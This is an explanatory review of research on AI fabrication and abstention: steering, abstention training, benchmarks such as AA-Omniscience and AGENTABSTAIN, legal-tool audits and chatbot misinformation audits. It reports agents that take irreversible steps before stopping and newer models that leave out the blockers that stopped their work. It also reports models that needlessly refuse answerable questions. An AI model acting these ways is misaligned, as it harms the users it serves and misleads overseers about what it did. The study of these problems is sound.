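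The small losses in the last column matter because right answers greatly outnumber errors on known facts. With ordinary prompts, Llama got about 11 of every 100 known facts in Natural Questions wrong. At the rates in the table, steering every answer would correct two of those 11 errors and spoil six of the 89 right answers. The same calculation gives a net loss in all six rows. A developer could avoid much of this loss by steering only when a probe predicts an error, but the probe may not work on other subjects.

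Stronger steering involves the same trade-off. In a trial on Llama to choose the settings, Simhi and colleagues steered a different part of the model, which corrected 32% of the errors on known facts but preserved only 85% of the right answers. Steering the full activations of five layers preserved none of the right answers. This makes it more plausible that Roy and colleagues' steering garbled the output, because they also changed a layer's full activations.

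Simhi and colleagues also studied mistakes that a model makes with high certainty about facts it has learned. These made up 9–43% of the errors on such facts, depending on the model and the measure of certainty. Filters that withhold uncertain answers missed many of them. Filters that used a probe caught more, especially after the researchers added examples of confident mistakes to the probe's training data. Here the internal signal was useful for withholding answers without steering the model.

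### Training the steering into the weights

Steering can also aim for abstention instead of a correct answer. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) developed a method called CASAL that computes a steering direction once and then trains the model to produce the steered activations by itself. It has three steps:

1. Ask the model each question ten times. Label the question known if at least seven answers are right and unknown if at least seven are wrong, and drop the rest.
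2. Record the activations at one layer at the end of each question, before any answer. Subtract the average for known questions from the average for unknown questions to get a direction v.
3. Set a target for each question, a + αv if it is unknown and a − αv if it is known, where a stands for its original activations. Then train part of that one layer to bring its output close to the targets.

The training minimizes the squared distance between the layer's output and the targets, without telling the model to write "I don't know". The method relies on the model already having some tendency to decline unfamiliar questions, and it strengthens the internal difference behind that tendency. Training takes little compute because it changes only part of one layer. With 640 examples, CASAL matched or outperformed standard methods that used 12,800.

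Yang and colleagues measured transfer by training on TriviaQA and testing on EntityQA, a different set of factual questions. The table compares CASAL with supervised fine-tuning, preference training and GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that TruthRL uses.

| | Unknown questions: attempted | Known questions: declined | Known questions: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.7% | 12.9% | 95.8% |
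| Supervised fine-tuning | 23.1% | 29.8% | 80.8% |
| Preference training | 18.3% | 22.0% | 87.4% |
| GRPO | 12.8% | 17.3% | 85.2% |
| CASAL | 11.7% | 13.8% | 95.8% |

The accuracy figures must exclude the questions a model declined to answer, because some rows would otherwise add up to more than 100%. If so, the model correctly answered about 83% of the known questions both before and after CASAL, compared with 57–71% after the other methods. This is much better than most abstention training achieves on a new dataset.

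The first row's figures, 50.7% and 95.8%, also appear in the paper as results for a different test, which uses TriviaQA questions from the web. Another table gives the untrained model an accuracy of 88.6% on EntityQA. One set of numbers may be a copying error. An error in the first row would change the size of the improvement over the original model, but not the comparison between trained models.

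CASAL's other results are mostly favourable. The model's scores on MMLU, school mathematics and graduate-level science questions stayed within about half a point of the original's. Ordinary steering at run time reduced fabrication about as much as CASAL did, but it made the model less accurate on questions it could previously answer.

But CASAL did worsen performance on known questions in some datasets. On PopQA, accuracy on these questions fell from 91% to 85%. In a model that answers questions about photographs of food, CASAL cut the share of unknown questions attempted from 72% to 33% but raised needless refusals from 14% to 25%. All the questions had short answers, and the labels leave out questions that the model gets right about half the time, which are the hardest to sort and the most likely to cause over-refusal.

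### From multiple choice to free writing

In a study from November 2026, Raj examined how strongly a developer can steer a model before its other abilities suffer. The study covers four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including fabrication, refusal, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user thinks) and a preference for immediate rewards. Raj steered each behaviour in both directions in each model, which makes 56 combinations.

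For each combination, Raj first chose the layer at which steering had the largest effect. He then chose a steering strength, limiting the loss of accuracy on MMLU, the science questions of ARC-Challenge and the text continuations of HellaSwag to protect the abilities they measure. In the main setting, he picked the strength with the largest effect on behaviour among those that lowered accuracy on each benchmark by no more than three percentage points, even at the pessimistic end of the margin of error. He then kept the settings fixed, whatever the test results.

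On new questions of the same kind, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points, almost the same as the 12.5 on the questions used for tuning. These averages cover all the settings chosen under limits of one, three and five points. Random directions of the same length had almost no effect, so the increase depended on the learned directions, not just on disturbing the model's internal state.

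Other abilities were protected less reliably. In the main setting, 55 of the 56 combinations used some steering. On new benchmark questions, 44 of those 55 still met the three-point limit, but only 40 of those 44 also clearly changed the behaviour. Some of the failures may be due to the cautious margin of error rather than real damage.

Raj then applied the fabrication settings, unchanged, to 150 TruthfulQA questions, each with a true and a false option. Steering moved the models' choices as intended in seven of eight cases. Steering against fabrication raised the probability of the true option by 9.2 points in Llama 2, 5.1 in Mistral and 4.2 in Llama 3.1. In Qwen2.5 it lowered the probability by 1.8 points, which is within the margin of error. A direction learned from one set of questions therefore transferred to another, at least where the model only had to choose between two answers.

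In free writing, it did not. Raj gave the models 24 prompts for each of three behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol scored each response from 0 to 4, where a higher score means more of the behaviour, without being told which model or setting had produced it.

| | Steered against | Not steered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Fabrication | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

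Sycophancy rose and fell as intended when Raj steered the models towards and against it. But steering them against fabrication made them fabricate more, by about as much as steering them towards it did. The same settings had made three of the four models more truthful on TruthfulQA.

Individual responses could still make steering look effective. One prompt falsely assumed that some Western countries have shorter paid vacations than the United States and asked which ones. When steered against fabrication, Llama 3.1 replied that Americans generally have shorter vacations. When steered toward fabrication, it named Britain, Australia and New Zealand as examples. Raj picked this example for its contrast, and the averages show that such cases were not typical.

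The rise from 1.86 to 2.08 is small, and it is based on about 90 sets of responses scored by one automated judge. Nobody checked the judge's scores against human ratings. Raj also excluded five of the fabrication prompts because Llama 3.1, when steered towards fabrication, never stopped writing. The evidence that steering failed to reduce fabrication in free writing is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made fabrication worse.

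The difference between the two tests may come from how long steering acts. In the two-option test, it only needs to change a single choice between prewritten answers, whereas in free writing it acts on every token, and small disturbances can add up. The model also has to supply the facts itself in free writing, and steering it towards factual answers doesn't provide any facts it lacks.

The side effects fit that explanation. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require a written solution, fell by an average of 10.2 percentage points across all seven behaviours. The protected benchmarks only require choosing between given options. Each combination was tested on just 64 mathematics problems, and the fall could have been due to chance in 42 of the 56 combinations, but the other 14 showed a clear loss.

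The models also became worse at predicting ordinary text. Their perplexity, which is higher when they give the actual next word a lower probability, rose by an average of 6.6% on Wikipedia articles, and stronger steering generally caused a larger rise. These averages cover every steered behaviour, so they don't isolate the damage from the fabrication directions, but they do show that limiting losses on three benchmarks can still allow larger losses elsewhere.

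### Forecasting side effects

Steering can also have side effects on a model's behaviour. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered each of three models along directions for about 50 behaviours and measured the effects on 67 behaviours, ranging from explaining code to comforting a user. A separate model scored about 128,000 responses from each of the three models for every behaviour, on a scale from 1 to 4.

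Between 33% and 50% of behaviour pairs showed a clear side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. A typical effect changed the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points, while steering in random directions changed it by less than 0.01. Much of the variation followed one pattern, in which a model either gave fuller explanations and took more initiative or became terse.

That pattern matters for fabrication because a steering direction that makes answers shorter can remove true statements along with false ones. A test of steering in long answers therefore has to count both the supported and the unsupported claims that disappear.

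Two traits could also affect each other in opposite ways. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model more open about its uncertainty, but steering towards openness about uncertainty made it less thorough. This happened in 18–26% of the pairs of traits that had clear effects both ways. A developer who steered a model to admit doubt could therefore unintentionally make its answers less complete.

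Developers sometimes look for side effects by checking whether two steering directions are similar. Similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. It has the same value whichever direction comes first, so it can't predict when steering towards one behavior increases another but steering towards the second decreases the first. Low similarity to the refusal direction didn't guarantee safety either, which matters because steering towards truthfulness can weaken safety refusals.

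Ong and colleagues propose a forecast that doesn't require steering the model at all. From ordinary responses, they learn a matrix W that predicts how activations at the steered layer will appear a few layers later. They also train a probe r for each behaviour at that later layer. For a steering direction v, the forecast is

predicted side effect = (W × v) · r

The product W × v estimates the change the push causes at the later layer. The dot product of that estimate with r measures how far the change points towards the other behaviour. A positive result predicts more of that behaviour and a negative result predicts less.

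The method correctly predicted the direction of change for 68–78% of the tenth of side effects it forecast to be largest. Always predicting the more common direction would have been right for 50–58% of them. The method was weaker at ranking which behaviours would change most. Its forecast rankings had a correlation of 0.27 to 0.39 with the measured rankings, where 1 is a perfect match. A developer could use the method to decide which side effects to test for first, but would still have to run the tests.

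## How released models do across many subjects

Most of the experiments described so far changed one thing about a small open model and measured the effect. Tests of the much larger commercial models that most people use show how often current systems fabricate across many subjects, but these tests can't isolate the effect of a single fix. A new version may be larger, reason for longer, and have newer training data and different abstention training, and developers seldom explain which of these changed. For example, OpenAI disclosed few details of how it built GPT-5.5, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*.

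### A test covering 42 topics

The AA-Omniscience benchmark tests models' recall of facts from business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics, without documents or web search. Jackson and colleagues used GPT-5 to draw the questions from authoritative publications and to rewrite or discard unclear ones. One draft question was which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. The revision specified a Privy Council case from 2020, so that only one answer would be right. Another question requires the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place.

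They also tried the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set was hard, so a model that fabricates answers to a third of them should do much better on everyday questions.

Artificial Analysis tells every model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. Artificial Analysis then reports accuracy, the net score (right answers minus wrong ones) and the hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly).

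In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the original 6,000 questions with a set of 3,000. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it removed questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had published, corrected others and added new ones. Scores on the two sets are not directly comparable.

The benchmark also counts towards the company's general ranking of models, with a weight of 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding fabrication (one minus the hallucination rate). Kalai and colleagues blamed much of today's fabrication on scores that reward guessing, but these weights can penalize it. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 5 wrong, and declines 35. If it guesses on ten of those 35 and gets half of them right, its accuracy rises from 60% to 65%, but its hallucination rate rises from 12.5% (5/40) to 29% (10/35). The benchmark's contribution to the model's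 ranking score falls from 10.4 points to 10.1, out of a possible 15.

### The leading models in late 2026

In early November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score on the new questions, at 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The published scores also allow a reader to work out how often a model was right. If a is accuracy and h the hallucination rate, both as fractions, then the model gets h × (1 − a) of the questions wrong, so

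net score = a − h × (1 − a)

a = (net score + h) / (1 + h)

Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, which gives an accuracy of (0.54 + 0.11) / 1.11, or about 59%. The table shows rounded results per 100 questions, calculated from Artificial Analysis's figures. Risk here leaves out answers that were partly right.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
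| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 24% |

Fable 5.1 gave about nine more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. Carbon is therefore the better choice if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about half the benefit of a right one. Opus 5.5 falls between the two. Its accuracy was no higher than 66%, so it answered at most about 18% of the questions wrongly.

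Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. But it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, because otherwise its net score would have been among the top three. On the old questions, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis had recorded in September was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. A model that small can answer few of the questions correctly, so it can score 1% only by declining to answer nearly all of them.

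OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the old question set in September with a net score of 44, one point ahead of Fable 5.1. At maximum reasoning effort, its hallucination rate was 51%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). If its net score at that setting was also about 43 or 44, it answered about 62% of the questions correctly and 19% incorrectly.

### Three families across versions

Artificial Analysis used the old questions from November 2025 until October 2026, so they allow a longer comparison. The table gives results per 100 questions for several model versions from each of the three companies. Figures that were not published directly are calculated with the same formula.

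| | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56 | 39 | 88% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 50% | 29% |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 49 | 81% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 86% | 39% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 49% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46 | 20 | 36% | 30% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65 | 22 | 64% | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 73% | 26% |

Google's models come closest to a clean experiment. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro was far more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but both had a hallucination rate of 88%. The newer model was therefore no more likely to decline to answer when it didn't have the correct answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, had almost the same accuracy as Gemini 3 Pro (55%, down from 56%), but Artificial Analysis found that it gave over 40% fewer wrong answers.

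Gemini 3.1 Pro answered fewer questions than Gemini 3 Pro but still got 55 of every 100 right. Randomly withholding Gemini 3 Pro's answers until it answered equally few would have left about 46 right. The new version was therefore much better than chance at avoiding wrong answers. It may still decline some questions that Gemini 3 Pro got right, since the totals would look the same if it had learned ten new answers and stopped giving eleven old ones. Only a question-by-question comparison of the two models could rule that out.

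OpenAI's models show that later releases can lose an earlier reduction in hallucination. GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%, but Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics, lists GPT-5.1 at 51%. GPT-5.1's net score was between 0 and 4.8, so its accuracy must have been between 34% and 37%, slightly below GPT-5's 39%. Per 100 questions, it gave roughly 16 fewer wrong answers and two to five fewer right ones, which is a good trade for most purposes. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in April that GPT-5.5's rate was 86%. That model's successor reached 92%, before the rate fell back to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, which was also modestly more accurate. The models ran at different levels of reasoning effort, which may explain some of these changes.

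GPT-5.5 gave 12 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than GPT-5, and a smaller share of its answers were wrong, although its high hallucination rate makes it look less reliable. It had much more knowledge than GPT-5 but still guessed at most questions outside that knowledge. Adding knowledge reduces fabrication only for the facts added, so users who ask about anything else are no better protected than before.

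Anthropic's models became more cautious, then less cautious. Claude Opus 4.7 gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than Claude 4.1 Opus. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5's net score was 7 points higher than Opus 4.8's, but its hallucination rate also rose, from 36% to 50%. The net score rose only because Opus 5 got many more questions right.

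Fable 5.1 showed no such benefit over Fable 5. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2% and the hallucination rate from 63.6% to 72.6%. Fable 5.1 gave 1.8 more right answers per 100 questions and 1.8 more wrong ones, so the net score didn't change. It declined only 6.6% of the questions, so abstention could prevent few errors.

### Whether a gain holds in every subject

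An overall score can hide large differences between subjects. In the original results, Claude 4.1 Opus led on net score in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 led in business, and xAI's Grok 4 led in health and science. A smaller model, Grok 4 Fast, came seventh in science but sixteenth overall. Jackson and colleagues conclude that people should choose a model by its results in the field where they will use it.

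These rankings combine knowledge with abstention, so a model may lead in law because it knows more law or because it guesses less often. Checking whether Gemini 3.1 Pro's caution extends to every subject would require comparing right and wrong answers in each subject before and after the change. The test has enough questions for this comparison in broad fields but not in single topics. Its 3,000 questions average about 71 per topic, and if a model gets 20% of those wrong, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. At the same error rate, the margin for a field with 500 questions is about 3.5 points.

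All the questions are in English, and many come from American and British sources. A model that abstains well on American law could do worse on the law of a country that appears less often in its training data.

### Why figures for the same model disagree

In OpenAI's 2025 comparison on SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini had a hallucination rate of 33% by Artificial Analysis' definition, against 99% for o4-mini, and its accuracy was only two percentage points lower. A few months later, Jackson and colleagues measured a rate of 81% on expert questions for GPT-5, a larger model from the same generation. Both results can be correct, because the models and the questions were different, but someone who had read only OpenAI's comparison would have expected a lower rate from GPT-5.

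Search access matters even more. GPT-5 gets nearly all of SimpleQA's questions right with web search, but it got only 39% of AA-Omniscience's right without it. Neither figure predicts the other. A company that connects a model to the web needs a test that checks citations, while one that runs a model on confidential files without web access needs a test of the model's memory.

Some of the answers behind Fable 5's published scores came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which may have made Fable 5 look more cautious than it is. When Anthropic's safeguards flag a request to Fable 5, they can pass it to Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but Artificial Analysis (2026) saw it in about 8% of the tasks in its general ranking, mostly science questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. The rate was probably higher because the tests contain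 more advanced science than ordinary conversations do.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that another testing company, Vals AI, published one set of scores that included Opus 4.8's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Vals AI also reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. If a tester counted these safety refusals as "I don't know" answers, the model's hallucination rate would fall even though it was no better at recognizing which questions it would get wrong.

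Changing the grader can also change a model's score. Fable 5's net score on AA-Omniscience was 40 at its launch in June 2026 and about 43 by September. Between those dates, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the models that grade several of its tests and noted a slight rise in scores. If the new graders account for those three points, differences of that size between versions tested months apart are weak evidence that the models themselves differ.

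### Invented concepts and specialist models

A benchmark needs reference answers, which are hard to collect for very obscure subjects. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) avoids this problem by using more than 60,000 invented concepts, so any explanation a model gives of one is fabricated.

They created the concepts by recombining parts of real names. Replacing a word in "nuclear chemistry" gave "entermolecule chemistry", and joining pieces of real events gave "Battle for Wagner". They kept only names that never appeared in a 2.3-trillion-token text collection. They asked models whether each concept existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated. A second model judged whether each response was an abstention.

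When asked directly whether a nonexistent concept existed, six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters wrongly said yes in 16% of cases. When asked what the concept meant, they invented an explanation in 33%. The second question implies that the concept is real, and the models often accepted that premise.

Abstention also varied with the kind of concept. When asked for a date, Gemini 2.5 Pro made one up for 2% of the invented technical terms but 33% of the invented events, works and places. Larger models did not always do better. Llama 3 70B made up explanations for 51% of the invented terms, compared with 26% for Llama 3.1 8B.

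Jung and Gonen propose that invented concepts can stand in for rare real ones. They compared eight models' abstention rates on invented, rare and common concepts, across four kinds of question and two sets of concepts. The rates for invented concepts had a correlation of 0.755 with those for rare concepts and 0.322 with those for common ones. This is evidence that a model cautious about invented names is also cautious about obscure real ones. It doesn't show that fabrication is equally common for both, because the comparison counted only whether a model answered, and an answer about a rare concept may be right.

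Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen models abstained most often on invented concepts, but they also tended to abstain more on common ones, which suggests that some of their success came from declining more in general. A response that correctly rejects an invented concept may still contain false statements. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 abstentions by hand and found that 11 included a fabrication about something related, which can't be detected by counting abstentions.

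They also tested whether training a model for a profession helps it recognize invented terms in that field. MedGemma, a medical model, fabricated on 47% of the questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model Gemma 3. But the other two specialist models did worse than Mistral, the general model they came from. BioMistral fabricated on 76% of the medical questions, compared with 67% for Mistral, and the legal model SaulLM fabricated on 90% of the legal questions, compared with 64% for Mistral.

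Training on medical or legal text may have taught these models to write fluently in the style of the field without teaching them to recognize terms they didn't know, so they explained invented terms as if they were real. The three comparisons can't confirm this, because the specialist models were trained in different ways. Jung and Gonen also didn't report how often the specialist models declined questions about real terms, so MedGemma's lower rate may partly reflect needless refusals. Still, a hospital or law firm can't assume that a specialist model fabricates less in its own field.

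Web search often helps with invented names, since a search that finds nothing gives the model a reason to abstain. Jung and Gonen noticed this in commercial chatbots. They expect it to help less with rare real concepts, where a search may return some information but not enough, and where privacy rules prevent searching.

### Agents that should stop

AI systems increasingly work as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks such as booking travel or editing files. An agent that fails to abstain can do lasting damage. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an imaginary customer who tells an agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The agent cancels the flight and then discovers that no suitable seat exists. It honestly reports that it could not rebook, but the customer no longer has a flight.

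The benchmark contains 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. Each pair has one version in which the agent has everything it needs and another in which the researchers changed one detail so that the agent should refuse or ask a question. Some problems are visible from the start, such as a missing detail, contradictory instructions or a lack of suitable tools. The agent can discover others only while working, for example when a tool fails or two records disagree. In one task, an agent must confirm that a policy document is the approved 2024 version before summarizing it, but the year is 2024 in the document's own data and 2025 in the official registry.

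For tasks that change something, software checks whether the agent took the critical step, and a second model checks whether its final message declined the task. An agent scores on a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that acts at random with probability p succeeds on p × (1 − p) of the pairs, at most 25%.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 59.5% of the pairs correctly, and 13 models scored below 50%. The models include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 but not their successors. Liu and colleagues found that the ability to stop was largely independent of the ability to complete tasks, so more capable agents won't necessarily be safer in this respect. Some agents took an irreversible step before declining, as in the flight example, and a test based only on the final message would have counted those cases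 as successes.

It is unclear whether a model that answers "I don't know" to factual questions will also stop when it should as an agent. In April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a higher net score on AA-Omniscience than Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, and it also came first on the agent test. But one model leading both tests is weak evidence of a connection, and the tasks require different skills. A model can answer "I don't know" based on its confidence in an answer, whereas an agent has to check whether a seat is available before cancelling a ticket.

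Agents can also mislead people about their own work. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, the new models more often failed to mention that something, such as a missing file, had blocked their work. A user who receives a report that looks finished may not realize that the agent never read one of the documents the report was supposed to cover.

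This resembles displacement, since one kind of misconduct became rarer and another more common. But OpenAI changed the whole model between versions, so we can't conclude that training against improper actions caused the omissions. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. Developers who build their own agents on the same models would need to add similar instructions and check that they work for other kinds of tasks.

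## Errors in products that already use these fixes

Lawyers, voters and people following the news already use products that include some of these fixes. Legal research tools answer from databases of court decisions, and many chatbots search the web before answering questions about current events. Outside auditors can count the errors in such a product, but they usually can't switch off a fix to see what it changed. A few audits approximate that comparison by asking a model without the fix the same questions, or by repeating a test after the product changed. The other audits can show that errors remain, but they can't show that a fix moved them.

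### Legal research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which dominate legal research in the United States, launched AI tools in late 2023 and early 2024. The tools use retrieval augmentation, and both companies advertised them as avoiding hallucinations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They registered their 202 questions publicly before the test, so they could not later favour the ones the tools got wrong.

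The researchers graded the answers by hand and counted two kinds of error as hallucinations. One was a false statement, such as a claim that same-sex couples have no right to marry in the United States. The other was a correct statement with a source that doesn't support it, such as citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, for the right to same-sex marriage. They graded refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. Another grader, who had only the written criteria to go by, agreed with the original grades on 85% of a sample of 48 answers.

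The table shows results per 100 questions. The last column, calculated from the others, leaves out incomplete answers.

| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | about 18 | about 47% |

Practical Law hallucinated on about the same share of all questions as Lexis+ AI, but it gave far fewer complete answers, and nearly half of those contained a hallucination. It searched only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, not court decisions or statutes, so it often lacked the material to answer.

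Magesh and colleagues also put the questions to GPT-4 without any documents. This is the nearest thing to a before-and-after comparison, especially for Westlaw's tool, which appears to run on GPT-4. The legal tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but Westlaw's tool and Practical Law also answered fewer questions, and their direct answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Much of their apparent advantage may therefore have come from answering less. The researchers also told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which discourages abstention and so favoured the legal tools.

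Many of the remaining errors involved real cases. When asked for notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI returned a real decision by a different judge. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the court held. It also described Nebraska's highest court as having reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do.

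The two main products failed for different reasons. The researchers compared each answer with the documents the tool had listed and judged that poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers but only 20% of Westlaw's. Faulty reasoning contributed to 61% of Westlaw's, often when the right documents were present. Better retrieval would therefore help Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw. Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219, which gave them more chances to contain an error.

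One safeguard in Westlaw's AI tool may have made errors harder to find. Westlaw puts a red flag on cases that are no longer good law on at least one point. The researchers never saw the tool cite a flagged case, but it sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled decision without a citation. They suggest that the tool writes its answer first, then adds citations and suppresses the flagged ones. If so, the filter left the bad claims in the answer and removed the reader's best means of checking them. That would be displacement, but the researchers inferred the mechanism from the outputs and could not inspect the system.

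The audit as a whole gives weaker evidence of displacement. Its headline rate counts false statements and misused sources together, so it can't show whether retrieval replaced one kind of error with the other. The audit does show that LexisNexis's promise of "hallucination-free" linked citations holds only in the sense that the links lead to real documents.

The test used deliberately difficult questions and 2024 versions of the tools, so the rates are not estimates for everyday use or for current products. LexisNexis released a second version soon after the test. Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to Westlaw's tool and granted it only after the first results came out. LexisNexis's terms also forbade automated queries, which makes large or frequent audits difficult. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* still cites the 17–33% range, from the study's 2025 law journal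 version. It also cites *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 appeals court decision, as another example of hallucination by retrieval-based tools.

### Court filings with invented citations

In 2023, courts began sanctioning lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of such decisions from around the world, *AI Hallucination Cases*. He generally includes a case only if a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not normally enough.

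NPR (2025) reported 206 cases in July 2025. Charlotin had listed 1,352 by April 2026, and the AI vendor Vaquill found 2,184 on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. The total grew more than tenfold in 15 months, but the pace hardly changed, at roughly four or five new cases a day both before and after April 2026. Some of the new cases may be older decisions that Charlotin found late.

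Even a rising pace would not show that AI tools were becoming less reliable, because nobody counts the filings in which lawyers used AI without errors. Suppose lawyers file 1,000 AI-assisted documents a month and 2% contain an invented case, or 20 bad filings. If use grows tenfold while the rate falls to 0.5%, bad filings rise to 50. The number of cases found also depends on how often judges and opposing lawyers check citations, and they have more reason to check after each well-publicized sanction. Charlotin told NPR he suspected there were many more cases than he had found.

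Each case also involves a human failure, since someone signed and filed a document without checking it. Better tools or stricter law firms could each reduce the number of invented citations, and we can't tell from the total which did. The total also combines cases involving different tools, and those where a lawyer used a plain chatbot aren't evidence about whether retrieval works.

The total also can't show whether errors have moved from invented cases to false quotations and misdescriptions of real cases. Charlotin includes other kinds of hallucinated material but says that fake citations are typical. We would expect this even if misdescribed cases were common, because an opponent can expose an invented case with a quick search, but has to read a real case to find that it was misdescribed, and may then mistake the error for ordinary bad lawyering. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 change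 to court rules that covers both problems by requiring filings to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate.

The database is good evidence that people still file invented citations in court and face consequences for it, but it isn't evidence that any fix moved errors elsewhere.

### News questions that chatbots used to decline

Between August 2024 and August 2025, developers gave chatbots access to the web and had them answer more questions instead of declining, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested leading chatbots before and after these changes by asking them about false claims then circulating in the news.

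NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the share of chatbot responses repeating a false claim rose from 18% to 35%, while the share giving no answer fell from 31% to zero. The remaining responses debunked the claim, so their share rose from 51% to 65%. The chatbots answered more often, and the additional answers were split almost evenly between false claims (17 more per 100 responses) and debunks (14 more).

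This looks like displacement from unnecessary non-answers to false statements, but the pattern depends on which month the comparison starts from. The table adds figures from NewsGuard's *December 2024 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), its March 2025 edition and its June 2025 findings. The last column, risk, is the share of answers, excluding non-answers, that repeated the false claim.

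| | Repeated the claim | No answer | Debunked it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 38% | 51% |
| March 2025 | 31% | 11% | 58% | 35% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

Risk rose by about nine points between August 2024 and August 2025. Between December 2024 and August 2025, it fell by about 16 points, even though by the end of that period the chatbots no longer declined any questions. Someone who measured only from December would conclude that the chatbots had learned to answer more questions and answer them better.

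The chatbots improved on NewsGuard's "fail rate", which counts both false responses and non-responses and fell from 49% to 35% over the year. The headline that false information nearly doubled is accurate, but it leaves out that the chatbots also debunked more false claims.

The monthly figures vary partly because the claims change. The June 2025 audit, for example, used claims about the Israel-Iran war and Moldova's elections that had spread that month. In late 2024, the fail rate rose from 44% to 62% between two consecutive audits, too fast for a gradual change in the models to be the likely cause. The samples are also small, with 30 responses from each chatbot in June 2025. To measure properly whether web search displaces errors, someone would have to test the same chatbot on the same claims with search on and off.

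NewsGuard blames the errors on false material on the web, some of which Russian disinformation operations planted for chatbots to find. This is plausible, since models in controlled tests often repeated an error planted in a retrieved passage. Under this explanation, chatbots copied some of the errors rather than making them up. A chatbot without web access may decline to answer a question about an event that happened after its training, while one with access can find a false report and repeat it.

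Chatbots did better in a later test, debunking false narratives about three-quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). That test concerned foreign propaganda, so its figure can't be added to NewsGuard's series. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that people should compare chatbots with the search tools they already use, which were never neutral or fully reliable. By that comparison, a chatbot that repeats some falsehoods could still leave its users better informed than an ordinary search would.

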